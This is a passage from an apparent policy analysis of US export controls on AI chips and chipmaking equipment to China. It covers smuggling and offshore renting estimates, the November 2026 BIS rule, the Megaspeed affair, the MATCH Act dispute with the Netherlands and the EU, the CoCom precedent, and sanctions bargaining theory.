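Customs records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 chips at $40,000 each, roughly the price of Nvidia's B300. Their computing power would equal that of 80,000 H100s if they were all H100s, or about 280,000 H100s if they were all B300s. The true figure is probably closer to 80,000, since the B300 only came out in the second half of 2025. Some of the difference may not reflect smuggling, because countries differ in how they record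 goods that pass through a third port.

### Silicon that TSMC made for Huawei

The largest leak may have been of dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do a processor's calculations. Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend chips from the chipmaker TSMC, in violation of export controls. Huawei's 910C has two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for about 1.45 million chips, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is well above Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled finished chips.

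According to the same analysts, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. These chips needed about 2 million dies, so TSMC's silicon could have covered them all, though SMIC also made some. Statistics that count these chips as Chinese production therefore make China look more self-sufficient than it was. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by mid-2026.

Huawei got this silicon through front companies that TSMC failed to screen out. The United States has since required chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives designers in countries that face a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This kind of leak should be easier to stop than smuggling, because very few factories can make such chips. But in September 2025, after the first breach had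 become public, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was using shell companies to have network switches made at TSMC.

Smugglers also brought in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but on a smaller scale. Newly smuggled HBM accounts for only about 40,000 of the H100-equivalents that Huawei makes in 2026, though some of the company's older HBM stock was smuggled too.

### Chips that stay abroad

Chinese companies also run data centres in other countries. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send AI chips to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved this requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide caps on chip exports. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule, which made it arguable that the older requirement no longer applied either.

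The argument lasted a year, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had applied throughout. Quartz (2026) reports that the argument was over whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) explains that BIS allowed data centres that had received chips without a valid licence to keep using them until further notice. It is therefore unclear whether these chips count as smuggled or legal.

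A company can rent computing power without having a foreign branch. It sends its data to someone else's chips and gets back a trained model or answers to its users' questions. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not subject to the export rules, according to a client alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could therefore legally rent the use of chips that the rules barred it from buying.

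TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold their capacity to Chinese technology giants. At $40,000 per chip, each billion dollars buys 25,000 H100s, or 25,000 B300s, which are equivalent to almost 90,000 H100s.

### China's supply in 2026

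Epoch AI documented the smuggling of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents into China. This is about a quarter of what China acquired legally or produced itself, so those two sources must total about 1.2 million. The table combines that figure with the estimates for 2026, all in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Legal position | Total at end of 2025 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and chips made by Chinese firms | Legal, apart from Huawei's TSMC silicon | About 1.2 million | 500,000 from Huawei with Chinese memory |
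| Huawei chips with foreign HBM | Memory partly stockpiled, partly smuggled | Included above | 380,000 |
| Smuggled finished chips | Illegal | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | No firm figure |
| Chips at Chinese firms' foreign branches | Disputed until May 2026 | No firm figure | No firm figure |
| Rented chips abroad | Legal until November 2026 | 25,000 to 90,000 per $1 billion of chips | Same rate |

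The 2026 column leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese designers, as well as any H200s that Nvidia sold under the January rule.

Smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. Huawei shipped chips equivalent to another 700,000 to 800,000 H100s in 2024 and 2025. If TSMC made most of the silicon in those chips, breaches of the controls accounted for more than half of the computing power inside the country.

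### The rule of 16 November 2026

The new rule leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts the chips themselves instead of declaring that renting them out is an export. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator will need a licence.

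The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 215 B300s. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres are counted together. At 40 per cent of their advertised speed, 760 H100s would need ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer operations than that. The same 760 chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in five months. The threshold therefore prevents unlicensed training at the frontier but allows a lot of smaller-scale work.

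Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily take back a chip that is running in Malaysia, but a data centre that loses access to new chips will soon be out of date.

The rule requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export system.

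There are two main exemptions:

- **American companies.** Shipments to companies with headquarters in the United States need no licence for the five countries, as long as the exporter files monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.
- **Recommendation systems.** Data centres need no licence for the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their customers.

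The exemption for American companies is easy to defend because American courts have jurisdiction over them. It also seems to cover only the licence for the five countries, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need permission to serve large Chinese customers. The exemption for recommendation systems is harder to police. A company can use the same chips to recommend videos and to train a language model, and an inspector can't tell which it is doing by counting chips.

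The rule's effect depends heavily on how willing officials are to enforce it. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. McGuire, who used to work on technology and security at the State Department, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". If McGuire is right, the department that has to process the licences and find the violations did not want that work. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would replace the Diffusion Rule, but took no action until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

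### Megaspeed and the limits of customer checks

Export law relies heavily on sellers to know their customers, but Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed show that a seller may know, or be able to prove, little about them.

American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced chips to China as well as renting them out. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that suspicion began when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

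Huang acknowledged at the hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. But he testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls. Senators also asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang denied giving her confidential information, and Beijing called the espionage allegations baseless.

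Huang blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies, so a chip may have had several owners by the time a server disappears. That description is fair, but Nvidia also has little commercial reason to look closely at where its chips go, because it earns the same money whether a chip stays in Singapore or ends up in Shenzhen.

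What Nvidia knew matters legally because the worst penalties are for wilful violations. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department told Nvidia about Megaspeed. The government could have put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist without any new law or technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies wanted to do so, but that Commerce, which was in charge, did not.

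### Inspections and chips that report their location

An inspector does not have to check every server in a data centre. If a share m of the servers is missing and the inspector looks for n of them at random, the chance of noticing is

chance ≈ 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of servers are missing, checking 59 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If 1 per cent are missing, the same chance requires checking 299. A small team could do either check in a few days, provided that the inspector picks the servers and the operator opens the boxes. That is why Megaspeed's refusal was informative, although it proved nothing about what was inside.

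Repeating the checks would be harder. A server can be shipped elsewhere within days of an inspection, so BIS would need to return to many sites, in countries whose governments have to agree to the checks. More staff would help with this and with licence applications from five more countries.

Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits. One method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes:

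greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. The method does not reveal the chip's exact location, but ruling out China is enough. A slow reply is less useful, because it may mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy.

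Huang testified that Nvidia has deployed its own technology, called Fleet Intelligence, which helps identify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips and require sellers to report any diversion they learn of. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

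A location check would work best against the smuggling of new chips. It would do nothing about the hundreds of thousands already in China. A chip kept off the network could not respond to the check, so officials would have to treat a missing response as a reason to investigate. The check also would not detect renting, because it would correctly place a chip in Malaysia even if a Chinese laboratory were using it from Beijing. To detect renting, BIS needs to know who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers, and the November rule makes operators responsible for finding out.

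Rented chips are easier for the coalition to cut off than smuggled ones. A government can order the data centre to close an account, but it has to find a smuggled chip and get it out of China.

### Whether the leaks make denial pointless

Critics sometimes argue that if China gets the chips anyway, denial only costs American companies sales. Testing this requires comparing the computing power China gets through smuggling and renting abroad with what it could buy without the restrictions.

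If China took its old share of Nvidia's sales, unrestricted purchases in 2026 would be about 5 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that smugglers brought in 660,000 in that year alone, matching Epoch AI's median estimate for all earlier years combined, and that Chinese companies rented another $5 billion worth of the newest chips, or about 440,000 H100-equivalents. Together, that would be 1.1 million, a little over a fifth of what China could otherwise buy. Adding Huawei's whole output would bring the total to about 2 million. Even if smuggling in 2026 reached 1.6 million, the top of Epoch AI's range for all earlier years combined, the total would be about 2.9 million, well short of 5 million.

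These figures may slightly overstate how well denial works. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so they might not buy 5 million H100-equivalents even if they could. Smuggled Nvidia chips are also more useful to a laboratory than the same processing power from Huawei, because Nvidia's software is better. But the critics' conclusion would hold only if leaks were several times larger than the evidence supports.

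The leaks have still shortened the American lead. Without the smuggled chips, China would have had about a third less computing power at the end of 2025, and the sevenfold gap with the United States would have been nearly elevenfold. By the lag formula, that would have added two to three months to the American lead, or one to five months using Epoch AI's full range. If Huawei had also gone without TSMC's silicon, and SMIC could have replaced only a little of it, the gap would have been more than 20-fold and the lead about half a year longer.

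Half a year is about as much as the controls had achieved by late 2026, which the earlier estimate put at three to seven months. That estimate already accounts for the leaks, because it starts from the computing power China actually had. The controls have worked despite the leaks, but without the leaks they could have worked perhaps twice as well.

The critics have a better case if the aim is to keep China from training even one frontier model. The 29,000 H100s that would be enough to train a typical 2026 Claude model are less than 5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled. No plausible improvement in enforcement would keep a determined government from collecting that many. Enforcement would have to keep improving even to hold smuggling at its present level, because a wider shortage raises the price of chips in China and so the reward for smuggling them.

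## Keeping the supplier countries together

Prosecutors can only pursue illegal sales, and much of the equipment in China's chip factories was sold legally, because the Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies supply and repair machines for customers that American companies had to refuse. Denying China this equipment therefore depends on several governments imposing similar restrictions, although each would gain by being slightly more lenient than the others.

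### Everyone gains from a lead, and a few firms pay

Economists call this a collective-action problem. If denial gives the coalition a lead in AI, every member benefits, including those that gave up nothing for it. The lost sales fall on a handful of firms. A government that looks only at its own interest will stop its firms' sales if

s × B > c

where B is what stopping those sales is worth to the whole coalition, s is the member's share of that benefit, and c is the cost to its own firms.

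Suppose, for illustration, that stopping Dutch sales is worth €50 billion a year to the coalition, and that members benefit in proportion to the size of their economies. The Netherlands has about 2 per cent of the combined economy of the likely members, so its share is €1 billion. If the ban costs Dutch firms €4 billion a year in profit, the Netherlands loses €3 billion a year from a ban that leaves the coalition as a whole €46 billion better off. The other members could pay the Dutch €4 billion a year and still gain €45 billion.

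Members may also disagree about how much a lead in AI is worth. Reiners (2026) argues in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that European governments do not share Washington's interest in undermining China's AI sector, and that the EU even benefits when Chinese developers compete with closed American laboratories. A government that holds this view has little reason to give up sales, even if someone else covers part of the loss.

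A single lenient supplier can undermine the export controls of the others. A chip factory needs every type of machine but only one seller of each, so if three companies make good etching machines and two stop selling, the factory can buy from the third. Suppose each supplier's government has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its export controls in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all three keep them for five years is 0.95^15, or 46 per cent. With a single supplier, it would be 77 per cent.

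ASML is close to being the only supplier of lithography machines. That makes a lithography ban easier to maintain than a ban on etching machines, but it also puts nearly all of the cost on one company in a small country.

### ASML's business in China

Chinese customers paid ASML about €9.5 billion in 2025, or 29.1 per cent of its net sales, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2026 and 14 per cent in the second. The company expects China's share of total sales to be about 20 per cent for the whole year, so it must be counting on stronger Chinese sales in the second half or on substantial servicing income.

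ASML's dependence on China has fallen by nearly half since 2024, probably in part because Chinese stockpiling ended and the AI boom brought a rush of orders from chipmakers elsewhere. Dutch cooperation should therefore be easier to get than it was then.

If ASML stopped servicing machines in China, it could lose much more than the servicing revenue, because a chipmaker that can't get its machines repaired has little reason to buy more from the same company. ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades worldwide in 2025, a quarter of its sales. The usual estimate for servicing in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is about 3 or 4 per cent of ASML's total 2025 sales, which Manufacturing Dive reports as $38.2 billion. IO+ reports that as much as $9 billion of Chinese sales could be at risk.

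JP Morgan's estimate is lower. The bank thinks the controls now before Congress would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the foreign press. That is half of China's expected share of ASML's revenue in 2026, probably because ASML could still sell older, dry DUV machines to ordinary factories.

### What the MATCH Act would do

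In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the bill behind that estimate, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It would require two kinds of control on shipments to China and a few other hostile countries.

One ban covers chipmaking equipment sent anywhere in China. It applies to every type of equipment unless a hostile country already makes enough of that type, at a quality chipmakers elsewhere would accept, to meet 75 per cent of hostile countries' demand. The ban includes all immersion DUV machines regardless of what officials conclude about quality and volume, so ASML could no longer sell even the older NXT:1980i to China.

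The other covers particular factories, which could receive nothing subject to American export rules. They include every Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, every site owned by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. Suppliers also could not service machines at these factories. The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote maintenance advice. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the lack of a servicing ban in Dutch and Japanese rules a major gap.

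The countrywide ban exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own. This exemption covers the big memory factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, which removes South Korea's main reason to oppose the bill.

American officials would then have to bring the allies into line by a fixed date.

| Days after the bill becomes law | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 60 | Officials list the equipment and factories covered |
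| 90 | They brief Congress on talks with allies and on possible incentives |
| 150 | They certify, country by country, that an ally has matched the controls or that diplomacy has failed |
| 240 | Last possible date, if they grant a one-time extension because an ally is taking concrete steps |

If diplomacy fails, the bill would require the Commerce Department to extend American controls to the ally's machines, directly or by restricting the use of essential components. The department could control any foreign product that has any American content or contains a chip presumed to be made with American technology, and nearly every modern machine has one. ASML is especially exposed because its light sources come from California. The department could lift the controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

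Lawmakers have softened some details. They dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*, though existing rules already kept those machines from Chinese chipmakers. In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), that would give allies a 240-day deadline, replace outright refusal of licences with a presumption of refusal, and end the whole law after five years. Press reports in late November still described a deadline of 150 days.

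Whether the ban expires matters more to ASML than the extra three months, because China could be producing immersion DUV machines in high volume within five years if UBS's forecast is right. The Senate text has no end date and covers all such machines regardless of what China can make itself, so ASML could keep losing sales for years after the ban had stopped hurting Chinese chipmakers.

### The sponsors' argument

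The MATCH Act's sponsors say that denial already hurts American companies and benefits their foreign competitors. Senator Pete Ricketts, the lead sponsor, says in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that the present arrangement "puts American companies last". FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, adds that Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of older DUV machines because allied controls did not fully match American ones.

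The House Select Committee's figures partly support this argument, since American sales to restricted Chinese companies fell while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron rose. But most of that increase cannot have replaced American sales, because ASML makes lithography machines and no American company does. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition, but it sold the restricted companies less than half as much as ASML did in 2024. The complaint about unfair competition therefore applies to Japan, while the case against ASML's sales rests on how the machines help China, regardless of who sells them.

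John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, argues that ASML would eventually lose its Chinese market anyway, because Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and replace ASML. He is probably right about Beijing's aim, but ASML would still want the sales it could make in the meantime.

The ban on servicing is the part of the bill most likely to have a quick effect. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese factories full-time to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, and ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines would stop working within a year without these staff. ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful, because most of these engineers are Chinese and would stay in China if their employers left, probably at higher pay. Unauthorised dealers could also supply some parts, and Chinese firms already make competitive etching and deposition machines. China has no such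 fallback in lithography, so losing lasers and other parts could hold back its advanced chipmaking for some years. IO+ also reports a worry that chipmakers cut off from ASML would have a strong reason to take its machines apart and copy them.

### Europe's answer

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the bill went "way too far". He said that if it became law, his government would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). His immediate aim was to have it removed from the annual defence bill, because attaching it there had made it much more likely to pass soon (Xinhua, 2026, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*).

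Four days later Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Two of ASML's most important suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that European controls worked and that there was "no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. European companies may well be fully obeying European law, but the bill's sponsors object to what that law allows.

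Opposition continued to grow in December. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris, where President Macron, standing beside him, called for solidarity with members under economic pressure. The Dutch parliament warned Congress in a letter that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

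The Dutch government objects more to how the United States pursues denial than to denial itself. Under American pressure, it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. It complained about American restrictions again in 2023, but introduced its own controls that year and has tightened them several times since. Given this record, the Netherlands would probably give way again if Washington insisted. But even a threat that works can make an ally less willing to help with the next request. The Dutch foreign minister went to Beijing on 25 November and signed a joint declaration that reaffirmed the importance of consultations with China on export controls.

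Small members also face Chinese retaliation. When Beijing restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies suffered too. Reiners thinks Beijing would gladly punish the Netherlands as a warning to others. In 2026 China also adopted decrees with heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law.

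The Reagan administration tried something similar in 1982, when it ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers the comparison only partly fair. Europeans thought the pipeline vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act threatens particular companies. American officials have also been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese about chipmaking equipment for years.

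### The bill's fate in December 2026

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so lawmakers like to attach proposals that might not pass alone. But in 2026 the defence bill was itself contentious. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

The MATCH Act looked unlikely to become law until the Megaspeed affair weakened Jensen Huang, perhaps the most influential opponent of tighter controls. By 3 December it had clearance to be added to the defence bill. But on 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego had said the act was too broad, needed amending and might be delayed until 2027. Sjoerdsma was then on his way to Washington to argue against it. If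 this Congress does not pass the act, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Gallego still expects enough support for further restrictions, and one of the sponsors, Chuck Schumer, leads the Senate Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January.

Even if the bill passes, the White House will have some freedom in how strictly to enforce it. President Trump has tried to protect his relationship with President Xi, and a senior European official said that when asked about the bill, the White House described it as Congress's own initiative. ASML might therefore keep most of its Chinese business for now but lose it under a later president, which makes it hard for the company or its customers to plan.

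### How CoCom lasted 44 years

The nearest precedent for an equipment coalition is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. It began work in Paris in January 1950 and eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members were not bound by a treaty, but they agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

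Every decision had to be unanimous. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask for an exception, which any other member could block. In the 1970s the committee approved hundreds of exceptions a year, many of them for American companies. The United States began opposing exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

Discipline was weakest over trade with China. In 1952, during the Korean War, members adopted a longer list of banned goods for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the trade and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and most other members soon followed. The United States kept its own embargo but could not stop them.

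The worst known breach involved companies in Japan and Norway. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, delivered large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The sale was worth about $17 million, and the machines could shape propellers for quieter submarines. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities it was exporting a simpler model. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985, but the Japanese government at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the public learned of the affair only in 1987. Congress then banned Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years.

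CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, admitted Russia and gave no member a veto over another's exports.

CoCom lasted so long partly because its members feared the same enemy and relied on American troops for their defence. In the early years they also needed American aid, which countries could lose under a 1951 law if they shipped banned goods, although presidents were reluctant to cut it off. Members also gave up little trade, since the Soviet bloc bought only a few per cent of Western exports. By contrast, a single Dutch company now earns about a fifth of its income in China. Members also eased disputes by shortening the lists of banned goods in 1954 and 1958, when Europeans complained that the controls covered too many civilian goods.

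The coalition is in a weaker position than CoCom was in most of these respects. Europeans worry about China, but few fear an invasion. But controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment may not have to last nearly as long as CoCom's did. If the next few years are the decisive period, it would be enough for members to keep the controls for five years, which is how long Britain put up with the stricter China list. Over fifteen years, CoCom's history suggests that members would keep the controls on a few critical items, such as EUV machines, and bargain away much of the rest.

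The Toshiba affair is more worrying on a short timetable, because the breach stayed secret for three years and a similar one today could stay secret for the whole period that Anthropic considers decisive. Immersion DUV machines would be harder to hide than milling machines, because ASML knows where each one went and its engineers visit regularly. If those engineers have to leave China, the coalition will lose one of its best sources of information about how Chinese factories use the machines.

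Giving the Netherlands a vote in a committee like CoCom would also address part of the Dutch complaint. Under the MATCH Act, the US government alone judges whether an ally's controls are strict enough. CoCom's rules would have let the Netherlands veto American sales of H200 chips to China. No American administration is likely to accept such a veto, and Pax Silica, the American-led partnership of countries in the AI supply chain, does not substitute for a vote of this kind.

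### What members get in return

Under Amodei's proposal, coalition members would get free trade in chips and chipmaking equipment and a share of AI's economic gains. These benefits would compensate the Dutch for whatever ASML loses, but only if Dutch companies can rely on getting American chips and using American models.

In June 2026, the month Amodei published the proposal, the US government used export controls to restrict foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models, with no exemption for allies. It lifted the controls some weeks later, but ChinaTalk lists the loss of access to Fable, one of those models, among allies' grievances, alongside American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO.

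Allied governments learned that being an ally did not protect their access to the newest model, and that Washington could take it away without their consent. The Biden administration's short-lived caps on chip exports had earlier exempted only a small group of close partners, which left out Portugal and Poland, both members of the EU and NATO. Washington broke no promise to the coalition by withholding the model, since no coalition existed. A government may also have good reason to hold back a model that could help with cyberattacks until others have prepared for it, and a few weeks without the model did most foreign companies little lasting harm.

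One side of the bargain is also easier to reverse than the other. The United States can cut off access to a model within hours and restore it just as fast. ASML cannot so easily win back a Chinese customer that has spent three years learning to use machines from Shanghai Aishengna. The Dutch government would therefore be giving up the Chinese market almost permanently in return for a benefit that Washington can withdraw at any time.

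The coalition could narrow this difference by making commitments in advance. Members might agree to give a fixed period of notice before restricting AI exports to one another, or to hold back a dangerous model only by joint decision. They could also compensate suppliers directly. Ten per cent of ASML's 2025 sales is about $3.8 billion, little more than 1 per cent of one year's private investment in American AI, and chipmakers in member countries could cover some of that amount by ordering more machines. The Senate bill calls "positive incentives" the best route to agreement but does not name any.

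Money would not settle the argument over who decides Dutch export policy. A small member that wants secure access to AI would do better to ask for chips in its own data centres than for accounts with American AI companies. The US government would find it much harder to take back a chip in Eindhoven than to close an account, although the Dutch would still depend on the United States for the next generation of chips.

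## When denial gives bargaining power, and what it has bought so far

American pressure over chip exports has changed Dutch and Japanese policy several times. For the coalition strategy to work, denial must also change Chinese policy, which is harder. China would have to believe that denial will keep hurting it and that the coalition will end the denial once China makes the concessions the coalition wants.

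### Why a threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why both beliefs are needed in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A victim who expects a robber to shoot anyway won't tell him where the safe is, so every threat needs a matching assurance that compliance will prevent the harm. Schelling thought this assurance was especially hard to give when the threat is meant to make the target act, because the target also has to believe that one concession won't bring a demand for another.

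Denial can slow Chinese developers whether or not the coalition promises to lift its controls, but it gives the coalition bargaining power only if it is willing to lift them. According to Perry World House, President Biden's administration wanted as large a lead as possible over China in critical technologies. It did not offer to lift the October 2022 controls in exchange for anything. Hardly anyone tried to use those controls as a bargaining tool before 2025, so their record up to then can't be counted as a failure of bargaining.

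Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observed in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can cut others off. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system between banks, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. ASML and TSMC are also hubs, in the chip network. But Perry World House points out that this network is far less hierarchical than the dollar system, so Washington can't control it alone. China has its own hub in rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for car motors and missiles.

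A rival may refuse to make concessions even when denial hurts it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that governments are most eager to use economic pressure on adversaries, but that adversaries concede least. A state that expects more conflicts with the country pressuring it fears that conceding will weaken it in the next one and give it a reputation for yielding. Allies expect fewer conflicts, so they have less to fear from conceding. In the 1970s South Korea gave up its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after American threats, whereas North Korea froze its reactor in 1994 in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. Dutch concessions over ASML fit the same pattern. If Drezner is right, the coalition will win the fewest concessions from its main target.

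James Fearon, another political scientist, described a related obstacle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states may both prefer a bargain to a costly conflict and still fail to reach it, because neither can commit to keeping its word after the balance of power has changed. This commitment problem is severe when states bargain over things that themselves confer power, such as high ground on a border. AI chips also confer power, so if the coalition delivers them first, China becomes stronger and needs the deal less. If China first stops training its best models, it becomes weaker, and the coalition could still refuse to supply the chips. The two sides could reduce the risk by trading in instalments, such as a few thousand chips for each inspection of a data centre, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any one step.

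### How often economic pressure works

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, covers 204 sanctions episodes since the First World War. It scores each from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its aim, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. By that measure, 34 per cent succeeded. The rate was 51 per cent for modest demands, such as the release of a prisoner, but about 30 per cent for major changes of policy.

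Robert Pape thought even these rates far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) he re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found in 115 cases and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4 per cent. He thought force had decided 18 of the others and that in eight the target had never made the concession. He classed six as something other than economic sanctions and found three too unclear to judge.

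The true rate for a case like China's probably lies between the two. Both counts leave out threats that worked before the sender had to carry them out, but that doesn't help the case for chip controls, which have been in force for four years. Demanding that China limit its AI development would also mean asking an adversary with a huge economy for a major concession.

An earlier attempt to use trade as leverage over China went badly. In May 1993 President Clinton said he would renew normal US tariff rates on Chinese goods the following year only if China made progress on human rights. A year later he renewed them although, by his own account, China had not made enough progress. American companies wanted the trade, and China's leaders had guessed correctly that he would not carry out the threat.

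Pape's argument applies to only part of the coalition's case. He distinguishes sanctions, which are meant to change a government's mind, from economic warfare, which is meant to weaken it. Denial that slows Chinese AI without any deal is economic warfare, and its success depends on the size of the coalition's lead rather than on what Beijing agrees to.

### What relief is worth, and for how long

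A simple model shows how time affects an offer of relief. Suppose that denial costs China 100 a year in some unit, that Chinese substitutes shrink this cost by 25 per cent a year, and that Beijing discounts future gains at 5 per cent a year. The value of permanent relief starting t years from now is

V = 100 × e^(−0.25t) / (0.25 + 0.05)

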